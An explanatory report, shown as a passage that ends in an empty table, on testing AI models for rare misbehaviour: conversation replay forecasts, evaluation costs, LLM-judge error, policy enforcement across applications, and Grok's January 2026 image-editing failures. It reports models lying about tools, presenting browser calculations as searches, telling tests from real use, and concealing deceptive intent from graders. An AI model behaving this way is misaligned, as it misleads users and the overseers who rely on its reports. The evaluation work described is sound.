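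The replay had a harder time beating a forecast that takes much less work, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but a developer cannot know before release which categories those will be. The table shows some of the best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

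| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. It was forecast to nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21. A developer relying on the forecast would have stopped worrying about a growing problem.

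To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the users' requests the same, so any difference from the model's live behaviour had to come from the simulation. Such differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers had generated replies with different software from the live service, and have since fixed this.

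The GPT-5.4 forecasts were made less strictly in advance than the word "pre-registered" in OpenAI's summary suggests. The team registered forecasts on March 6, before the release, but improved the simulation afterwards and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It later corrected two errors in the comparison figures that had both favoured the new method. Williams and colleagues disclose this and say the new method's advantage over difficult prompts should not count as a confirmed result.

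Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, its imitations fooled a model looking for fakes 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without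 any of these aids, they fooled it 11.6% of the time.

Outsiders can apply the method to public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once if its true rate is 0.003%. The results were usually within about a factor of three of the rates in ChatGPT. But WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and consists mostly of short chats. The errors were also about 37 times larger for the failures most closely linked to agents.

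### What the replay still misses

OpenAI says its experiments could measure behaviour as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would occur 100 times a day at a billion conversations a day, but would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

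Finding a new kind of failure takes more than one example. The GPT-5.4 audit covered about 700,000 live conversations, for which the rule of three gives a limit of about 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues claim only that the audit would have found new kinds of misbehaviour above about 0.003%. Their limit is higher because they assume the auditing system needs ten examples to detect a pattern, and because they allow for several new kinds at once. It also assumes that the system never misses a pattern that appears ten times. The main evidence for the system's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but that behaviour was fairly common.

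The sample of ChatGPT conversations also left out business customers, companies that build on OpenAI's models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A harm concentrated in any of these groups could be much more common than forecast. The graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they may miss it in a model that does not write down its intentions.

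Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations to find rarer failures, as Dobi and colleagues do with risky posts at Pinterest. OpenAI has since introduced LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Selecting conversations this way helps only if the stored conversations contain situations that can trigger the failure. When a new model comes with new tools, people may use it in ways that don't appear in any earlier conversation.

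Incidents can reveal some of the failures that tests before release miss. After a model built for long tasks misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI paused its deployment and wrote new tests based on the failures. Improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in later use, but OpenAI could write these tests only because the failures had already happened.

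## What does it cost to keep testing as models and applications change?

A test written after one failure has to run again on every later model, because an update can bring the failure back. An organisation with many applications repeats the work for each of them, so the number of answers to grade is a product:

answers = applications × languages × policies × model versions × cases per test

### How many cases one comparison needs

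Suppose an application breaks a rule in 1% of its answers to a set of difficult prompts, and the operator wants to know whether a new model has raised that rate to 1.5%. With a few hundred cases, chance alone could easily produce such a difference. The standard formula for the number of cases to run on each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (the "5% level"), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (the "power").

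| Change to detect | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 |

If an application fails a tenth as often, detecting the same 50% rise in its failure rate takes ten times as many test cases, so safer applications cost more to test. When failures are very rare, a large enough test is unaffordable.

An organisation with 300 applications in 10 languages has 3,000 combinations to test. At 7,700 cases each, testing a single policy takes about 23 million graded answers per model version. Five policies, each with its own prompts, would take about 116 million, and six new models a year would bring the annual total to roughly 700 million. The operator can reuse an old version's results only if that version has not changed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers swap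 a model's weights behind the same address without notice.

Running 3,000 comparisons at the 5% level also produces about 150 false alarms per new model even if nothing has changed, and half of them look like rises. The operator can retest those 75 with fresh cases on both versions, which takes about 1.2 million more answers and leaves about two false alarms. But a real rise then has only a 64% chance of being detected, because it has to show up in both tests.

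Running the same prompts on both versions reduces the number needed, because both tend to fail on the same hard prompts. If 0.7% of prompts fail on both versions, 0.3% only on the old one and 0.8% only on the new one, about 3,500 prompts are enough.

### Pricing 23 million answers

The prices below are assumptions. The two rows for human review use the same three minutes per case as earlier, at $20 an hour for a trained reviewer and $50 an hour for a specialist.

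| Grader | Price per answer | One combination | All 3,000 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | $0.001 | $8 | $23,000 |
| Large language model | $0.01 | $77 | $230,000 |
| Trained reviewer | $1.00 | $7,700 | $23 million |
| Specialist | $2.50 | $19,000 | $58 million |

Human grading would take about 1.2 million hours per model version, or a year's work for 580 people. With a new model every two months, the organisation would need about 3,500 permanent graders.

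The price for the small model is realistic. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, puts the cheapest way to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam at $0.0004 a question. Grading a long conversation would cost more because the judge has more to read.

The table leaves out the cost of producing the answers. For a simple chatbot, a cent per answer adds $230,000. Testing agents costs far more, because each case is a session of reading files, calling tools and correcting mistakes.

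### Published bills

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues built, compares agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its first 21,730 sessions, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 7,700 sessions would cost about $14,000, and running that many for each of the 3,000 combinations would cost about $43 million per version.

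Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of individual evaluations. Most of these evaluations measure ability, but testing an agent for safety requires running the same kind of session.

| Benchmark | One evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent answers questions that need web research | $8 to $2,829 |
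| MLE-Bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproduces 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The wide ranges come from the choice of model, the token limit and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Spending more did not reliably improve results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

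A typical bill is lower. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 for running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks. An organisation that did this for 300 agents on each of six new models a year would pay about $1.4 million a year, for tests far too small to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%. The paper's total of $46,000 for 242 runs comes from the leaderboard's own data after the leaderboard added more runs, so it does not separately confirm the $40,000, although Hugging Face calls it an independent reproduction.

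Most of these costs also cover only one attempt per task. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Repeats matter for agents because one success can be luck. On a customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt had the same independent 60% chance, only 1.7% of tasks would pass, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. An operator estimating an average failure rate therefore learns more from new tasks than from repeating old ones.

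Human red-teaming is harder to price because developers often report the hours worked but not what they paid. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, the 4,720 hours of attacks on Anthropic's first prototype filter would cost about $236,000, and the 1,736 hours on its final system about $87,000. Experts in chemical or biological weapons probably charge more, and Anthropic paid some testers based on their results.

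Automated grading can also be expensive. PaperBench uses a model to check each attempt against a long list of criteria, which costs $66 a paper with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $830 with the larger o1. At METR's minimum rate, $830 would pay for more than 16 hours of a programmer's time.

### Cheaper models, longer tasks

The price of this kind of grading falls quickly. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If that continued, the $23,000 bill for the small judge would fall to about $1,800 after a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, which is still enough to make routine grading a minor expense.

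These declines are for a fixed level of ability. An operator can keep using a judge of the same ability while it grades well, but must test the model about to be deployed, which is usually newer and may use many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Across all the models in their data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or increased.

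Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes each model's average cost per task on its general index. In June 2026 the most expensive model, Claude Fable 5, cost $3.25 a task. By September its successor, Fable 5.1, cost $7.63, partly because the index had become harder. GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score for $3.26, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.18. Running 7,700 of these tasks would cost about $1,400 with Luna, $25,000 with Astra and $59,000 with Fable 5.1.

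The tasks are also getting longer. METR measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. On AISI's fitted curve, a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Even if the price per token fell 13-fold in a year, the longest tests would therefore still cost 40–80% as much as a year earlier. Only the newest models can finish those tasks, and they rarely get the full price cut.

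Evaluators can save money by stopping an agent after a set number of tokens, but this hides some of what the agent can do. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, an attempt that reached the limit would cost $50 instead of $2.50. An operator that chose its safeguards based on the lower-limit result would be preparing for a much weaker model. The limit matters less where agents can't check their own work. On a health benchmark, for example, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit.

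Tests also need replacing as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now reach near-top scores within months on evaluations meant to stay difficult for years. Replacing these evaluations takes human work. METR times people on its tasks, and Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Without such tasks, METR could only estimate the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 can complete as between 5 and 66 hours. The operator also has to run each new test on both the old and new models, because the old model has no results on it.

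### Testing some applications less

The organisation could cut costs by testing its most dangerous applications thoroughly and the rest lightly. Suppose it sorts its 300 applications into three risk tiers.

| Tier | Applications | Languages tested | Rise it can detect | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 10 | 1% to 1.5% | 2.3 million |
| Medium | 90 | 3 | 1% to 2% | 630,000 |
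| Low | 180 | 1 | 1% to 5% | 50,000 |

This cuts the total by 87%, to about 3 million. But if a low-tier application's failure rate tripled to 3%, the test would miss the change about six times in ten. The organisation would also learn nothing about how the application performs in nine of its languages, although some models fail most in English and others in Swahili.

An application's tier can also become outdated. A tool for summarising meetings may look harmless until the personnel department starts using it for disciplinary hearings. The application's owner therefore has to report changes in its users, data and tools, and someone has to move the application to a higher tier when those changes warrant it.

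Hugging Face describes Flash-HELM, an efficient method for ranking language models that runs cheap tests on every model and reserves detailed ones for the top candidates. A safety team could instead give every application a short test and spend the rest of the budget on those with the worst results. A short test will still miss an application that fails rarely but seriously, so the team also has to consider the possible harm when choosing which applications to test further.

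### Sharing results and using fewer cases

If the 300 applications came from 20 templates, testing each template in 10 languages would take 1.5 million answers. Testing by template works well for applications that differ only in their logo, and less well for those with different instructions, documents or tools. Even a setting can affect results. Kapoor and colleagues found that making a model reason for longer reduced accuracy in most of their runs. They also had to discard all results for one customer-service scaffold because it had leaked test data to the agent. If an organisation had applied those results to other applications, it would have copied the error to all of them.

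Pooling also hides failures in individual combinations. If a new model raises the failure rate in one of the 3,000 combinations from 1% to 50%, the average over all of them rises by less than 0.02 percentage points, which no test of ordinary size would detect.

Organisations can also share results. Hugging Face says that laboratories, academics and auditors often pay for overlapping test runs and then publish only a final score. Publishing a record of each answer would let the next team spend its money on new cases. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for these records.

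Using fewer test cases has worked well for ranking models. Researchers cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and others reduced the computing for a large collection of benchmarks 100- to 200-fold while keeping nearly the same ranking. For agents, the best general method Hugging Face cites achieves only a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction.

Neither method suits a test for uncommon failures. One has an error of 2 percentage points, four times the size of a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, so it could miss that rise. The other, for agents, keeps tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts passed, because these separate good agents from bad ones. But a safety test needs the tasks that agents almost always pass, because a new failure would appear there.

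### When a language model grades the answers

Replacing the trained reviewers with a small judge cuts the cost of grading from $23 million to $23,000. Companies usually justify the switch by reporting how often the judge agrees with people. Like accuracy, the agreement rate means little when failures are rare, because a judge that calls every answer harmless will nearly always agree with the reviewers.

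Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance, which would give that judge a score of zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments and found that raw agreement overstated their ability to tell answers apart by tens of percentage points. Judges' rankings also shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a company can't safely pick one from a public leaderboard. Two judges already in commercial use gave highly consistent verdicts when rerun, but strongly favoured answers based on their position in a comparison.

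Agreement also varies by language. A guard model that matches human judgments well in Korean can do much worse in Swahili. On subjects where experts disagree, such as mental health, a judge has no single human verdict to match.

If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the measured failure rate is 0.90 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p), where p is the true failure rate.

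| True failure rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10.8% |

The judge looks accurate when 10% of answers are harmful, so a validation set with many harmful answers would hide its error at lower rates. When the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is nearly three times as high. The rise from 1% to 1.5% appears as a rise from 2.9% to 3.3%, and detecting it takes about 24,000 cases per version instead of 7,700.

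*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's two error rates to correct the reported figure, much as the Rogan–Gladen formula does for prevalence. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems either treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times. The paper's own method builds the error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of answer.

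The judge's errors can also differ between models. Suppose the new version writes longer answers with more warnings, and the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of its harmless answers, compared with 2% of the old version's. If both versions actually fail 1% of the time, the reported failure rate rises by about half a percentage point, which is the size of change the test was designed to find. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one calibration for several models by default, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

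Calibration needs human labels. To measure a false positive rate of 2% to within 0.2 percentage points, people have to check about 19,000 harmless answers. At $1 each, that costs $19,000 per version, or $190,000 if each of the 10 languages needs its own calibration.

An organisation can instead have people review everything the judge flags. If the reviewers are right, the false alarms disappear, and the test needs about 8,600 cases per version instead of 24,000. Over 3,000 combinations, the judge would check about 26 million answers and people would review roughly 800,000, at a cost of about $800,000. However, the reviewers never see the harmful answers that the judge clears, so if a new model fails in a way the judge misses, all 300 applications can pass.

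## How can one policy be enforced consistently across many applications?

Suppose a company runs a reference tool for nurses, a homework tutor for children and a general assistant, and one rule forbids all three from helping anyone harm themselves. A user of each asks, "How many paracetamol tablets are dangerous?" The nurse may be checking a prescription, and the child may have found a packet in the bathroom. The adult using the assistant may be a careful parent or may be planning an overdose. The rule does not mention tablets or doses, so the team behind each application has to decide how it applies, and the teams can easily reach different answers.

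### From a written rule to a decision

The policy team first defines what counts as help. Labellers then sort example messages into allowed and forbidden, following a guide that explains how to apply the definition to real messages. The examples train a classifier, or go into the prompt of a language model that does the same job. The team then sets a threshold and chooses the action for messages that score above it. The table shows how the three teams might handle the paracetamol question, using invented scores and thresholds.

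| Step | Nurses' tool | General assistant | Children's tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Dose limits are part of patient care | Dose limits are safety information unless the user seems at risk | Medicine doses are outside the tutor's purpose |
| Labelling guide | Forbidden only if nurses write about harming themselves | Forbidden if the conversation contains signs of distress | Forbidden whenever a child asks about taking medicine |
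| Examples | Questions from hospital wards | Ordinary consumer chats | Homework chats and a few invented emergencies |
| Classifier's score | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Action above the threshold | Log the message | Answer cautiously and add a crisis line | Withhold the number and tell the child to fetch an adult |

The nurse and the adult get an answer, and the child is told to fetch an adult. All three results are defensible.

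However, the tutor has an unintended weakness because its team had no real emergencies to learn from and used invented examples. If a child writes "I ate the sweets from mum's drawer and my tummy hurts", the classifier may give the message a low score because none of those examples sounded like it. The tutor would then continue the fractions lesson instead of responding to a possible emergency.

Copying another team's threshold would not make enforcement consistent, because a score of 0.60 from one classifier can mean something quite different from 0.60 from another. Two applications with the same threshold but different classifiers can therefore treat the same message differently.

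Small errors also add up over the six steps. If each step preserves the policy team's intention in 97% of borderline cases, and the errors are independent, one application decides 83% of those cases as intended. All three applications decide the same case as intended only 58% of the time. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since a confusing case tends to be confusing at every step, but even careful teams should expect some unplanned differences.

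### Which differences are intended?

A difference between applications is intended when there is a reason for it based on the application's users, its purpose or the law, and the policy's owner has approved it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes internal rules that the company has rebuilt along these lines. Core requirements apply to every model, platform or application of a given type, while scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as open-ended conversation with an assistant that remembers the user. For that scenario, Microsoft requires measures against human-like behaviour and emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

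The same report describes several deliberate differences between products. Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a customer's email and documents, refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft's image model MAI-Image-2 has different safeguards on Foundry, a platform for developers, than in Bing Image Creator, a consumer application.

Thresholds can also differ on purpose. While testing an earlier image model, Microsoft's team noticed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children even though it didn't mention them. The team judged the possible harm serious enough to accept more wrong blocks, so it made the child-safety filter more sensitive.

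To find unintended differences, the company can write one set of borderline requests and decide in advance how each application should handle each one. With 200 requests and three applications, there would be 600 expected results. Comparing the applications only with each other would count every intended difference as an error and miss any mistake that all three share.

Microsoft's open-source framework ASSERT turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests that a team can run repeatedly. But Microsoft researchers have found significant weaknesses in AI judges, so people still need to check a sample of the judges' verdicts.

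Rules about actions are easier to apply uniformly than rules about meaning. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification lets a company state which agents may use which tools, and under what conditions. A rule such as "No agent may delete a customer record without approval" leaves much less to interpret than "do not help anyone harm themselves", but rules about actions still require some interpretation. For example, Cowork needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. Applying that rule requires judging whether "sort out the meeting with Priya" gave permission to email her.

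### How much do labellers and guard models disagree?

Two applications can behave differently because the people who labelled their classifiers' training data disagreed. In OpenAI's work on mental-health conversations, clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable. If the assistant's team and the tutor's team each relied on one such clinician, roughly a quarter of their labels would conflict. Mental health is an especially difficult subject, and labellers should agree more often on plain cases.

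Even 74% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds. If each clinician accepted half of the answers at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If each accepted 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time. The usual correction divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives 0.48 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

Using a single group of labellers for all applications would keep teams from interpreting the policy differently, particularly if the group records its reasons for deciding disputed cases and adds those cases to the guide.

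Guard models can disagree even more. In Chen's test on 238 legitimate Chinese legal questions, one classifier wrongly flagged 85 and another flagged 215, so they disagreed on at least 130 questions (55%) and at most 176. A company that used one in its legal research tool and the other in its general assistant would often allow such a question in one product and block it in the other.

A similar calculation is possible for the multilingual comparison of Qwen Guard and Gemma Guard, assuming both models labelled the same cases as either safe or unsafe. In Korean, Qwen Guard matched the human labels in all 50 cases and Gemma Guard in 44, so the models disagreed on six. In Swahili, Qwen Guard made 15 errors and Gemma Guard made 18. They may have disagreed on as few as three cases, if Gemma Guard made all the errors Qwen Guard did, or as many as 33, if they had no errors in common.

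Published scores usually don't show how often two guard models disagree, because they compare each model only with the labels. Suppose two guard models each check 1,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. Each catches 166 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 34 harmless ones. Both have precision, recall and F1 scores of 83%, but if their errors never overlap, they disagree on 136 of the 1,000 messages.

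### Where should the check run?

Using the same classifier everywhere removes this source of disagreement. Where the company runs it affects how many applications it reaches and how well it suits each one.

A company can enforce one policy across its applications by sending their model requests through a central gateway. When the policy team changes a rule there, the change applies to the next request from every application. The gateway adds a network trip to each request, and it cannot enforce the policy on requests that bypass it. For example, a team may have its own account with a model provider, or software the company has bought may contain a model that its supplier runs. The company can block direct connections to model providers from its own network, but it usually cannot redirect traffic inside a supplier's product.

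A gateway also receives only what the applications send. Unless each request carries a label such as "children's tutor", a nurse and a child who ask the same question will get the same decision. Collecting everyone's text in one place may conflict with the company's promises not to keep some customers' data.

The company could instead give its teams a shared library, a package of code that each team installs in its own application. The library can use information the application already has, such as whether the user logged in as a nurse, and it may not need an extra network trip. However, each team updates on its own schedule. Suppose 300 applications need a new version, and each week a quarter of the teams still using the old one install it. After four weeks, 95 applications still enforce the old rule, and after 12 weeks about 10 do.

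Teams that share a library can still enforce different policies. The documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to use one guard model with any-guardrail, an open-source library from Mozilla.ai. Each team supplies its own written policy when it sets up the model, so two teams could run the same code with different rules or different versions of the same rule. The company can avoid this by having the library fetch the current policy from a central store, which also makes policy changes nearly as fast as with a gateway.

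In a third arrangement, a cloud provider runs a filter beside its models and lets the customer adjust it. The filter, like Azure's default one, covers every application that uses those models, including those whose teams have never thought about filtering. But a setting that makes the filter stricter about self-harm cannot by itself make an exception for nurses who ask about doses. A company that uses two providers also has to work with two sets of categories.

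Most of the responsibility stays with the customer. Microsoft holds its cloud customers responsible for each application's safety systems and plug-in configuration. Even customers who buy a finished AI product have to set usage policies and make sure staff review its outputs. A customer with 300 applications can therefore end up with 300 separate configurations.

The last option is a classifier that reads the policy each time it checks a message. It can run in a gateway or a library.

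| Arrangement | Coverage | Added delay | Local fit | Speed of a policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central gateway | Every application that sends its traffic through it | A network trip plus the check | Good only if applications send context | Immediate |
| Shared library | Every application whose team installs it | Mainly the check | Good, because it can use the application's own data | As slow as the last team, unless the policy is stored centrally |
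| Adjustable cloud filter | Every application on that provider's models | Usually small | Limited to the provider's categories and settings | Quick for one setting, slow for hundreds |
| Classifier that reads the policy | Depends on where it runs | Long, because the model reasons first | Very good, because each application can have its own text | As fast as someone can edit and test the text |

A gateway with application labels is probably the best starting point for most large organisations, because it makes coverage easiest to check. Applications with unusual users can add their own checks. The main objection is that a mistake at the gateway affects every application at once.

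### A classifier that reads the policy

The best-known classifier of this kind is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 as two open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A developer gives the model a written policy and the text to check, which can be a message, an answer or a whole chat. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict.

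An ordinary classifier learns its rule from labelled examples, so a new rule requires new labels and more training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the written policy instead. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that a change takes hours instead of weeks.

The company with the nurses' tool could write one base policy on self-harm and add a paragraph for each application. The nurses' version would state that users are registered nurses and may ask about maximum doses. Each application's definition, labelling guide and examples would be in one document, so a reviewer could see how two applications differ by comparing their documents. The model also writes out its reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. This can help the reviewer see which sentence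 of the policy caused an unexpected verdict.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares the models on two public collections of labelled messages, using F1 scores.

| Model | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion, without the extra training | 80.4% | 76.7% |
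| gpt-oss, 20 billion, without the extra training | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| OpenAI's internal safety model | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 79.8% | 81.0% |

Training the models to apply policies raised their scores by 2.5 to 4.2 percentage points. The larger version did no better than the smaller one on either test, so an operator with similar content could use the smaller, cheaper one. GPT-5 scored below both versions on the first test and above both on the second.

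Applying several policies at once is harder. Maginative reports that the larger model reached 46.3% accuracy on OpenAI's internal test of this, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. If a case counts as correct only when the model gets every policy right, scores can be this low even when the model judges each policy fairly well. A model that judges each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, gets all five right in only 47% of cases. A company with many rules may do better to check them separately, although each check then takes extra computing.

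OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model can take a lot of time and computing. If it writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, the user waits two seconds for a verdict. Using the model only as the second stage of a cascade reduces the total time and computing. OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning of this kind in some recent launches, according to Maginative.

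Adjusting strictness also works differently. In Mozilla.ai's library, the model ends its reply with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", which leaves no score for a threshold. To make the tutor stricter than the assistant, the company has to change the policy's wording and then measure the effect on error rates. A single word such as "likely" could change thousands of decisions, so the company needs to run the shared test cases after each edit, before it goes live.

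### Knowing which applications exist

None of these arrangements can help with an application the policy team doesn't know about. Even the United States government's inventory may omit many, because the press count for 2024 is about 370 below the number that Brookings' growth rate implies. If both figures cover the same kinds of use, a new rule sent to everyone on the shorter list would have missed at least 17% of the uses on the longer one.

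To enforce a policy, a company needs more than a correct count of its applications. For each one, it needs to know who owns it, which model and which policy version it uses, who its users are and what languages they speak. It also needs to know every way people can reach the application, because a website, a phone app and a button in another product may each have separate checks.

Microsoft now requires teams that deploy AI applications bought from other companies to record each application's intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an internal registry. These applications are easy to overlook because nobody inside the company built them and they may not use its gateway.

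### How Microsoft and Google organise central review

A company can also use an inventory to identify which applications need a closer look before release. At Microsoft, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten per working day. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign a risk level and the matching requirements. This saves experts' time and means that two teams with the same answers get the same requirements. However, a wrong answer can give a risky product too low a risk level, and Microsoft has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

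The most serious cases go to a separate programme for sensitive uses, which are those that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which publishes companies' accounts of their own practices, explains that teams must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI of any such use. The programme handled more than 450 cases in the same 12 months, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has received since 2019. Over 30% involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers.

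Copilot Health, which answers questions using a person's medical records and data from wearable devices, went through this review. Reviewers and the product team were concerned that people leave out important details, such as a long flight before their calf pain began. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions, whereas a general assistant might reasonably answer a question about calf pain straight away. In May 2026, Microsoft released Copilot Health only to selected adults in the United States.

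Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate reviews for models and applications. A forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while central risk experts and several specialised forums review the many applications built on those models. Google also applies stricter protections for users under 18 and expands products to new countries in stages to leave time for safety work in each language. Its content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

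Google's division between model and application reviews suits a company with a few models and many products, because reviewers can examine a model once and then concentrate on what each product adds. It works only if the application review covers every way of using the model. The number of cases a programme handles is weak evidence of whether its reviews are that thorough, or of whether reviewers decide similar cases in the same way. A company could measure consistency by occasionally giving the same case to two groups of reviewers who do not know about each other.

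### Grok's image editing in January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok often did. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok had generated. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% showed people who appeared to be minors, according to the German broadcaster DW's report *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

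People could reach Grok's image tools by tagging the Grok account in a public post, pressing an "edit image" button on a picture, opening the Grok tab inside X, or using Grok's own website and app. X and xAI, the company that built Grok, restricted these routes at different times and to different degrees.

On January 9, the Grok account began telling non-subscribers that only paying users could generate and edit images. Gold's *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation* found that anyone could still use the edit button and Grok's website and app still made images for free. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) also reported that the separate app remained free.

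X announced stricter measures on January 14. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. In places where such images are illegal, including the United Kingdom according to TechSpot, X would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, both through the Grok account and in Grok on X. Gizmodo pointed out that the rules still differed depending on whether users tagged the account or used the Grok tab.

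The next day, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change pictures with the edit button. X had not mentioned Grok's separate website in its statement.

| Route | From January 9 | After the January 14 announcement |
|---|---|---|
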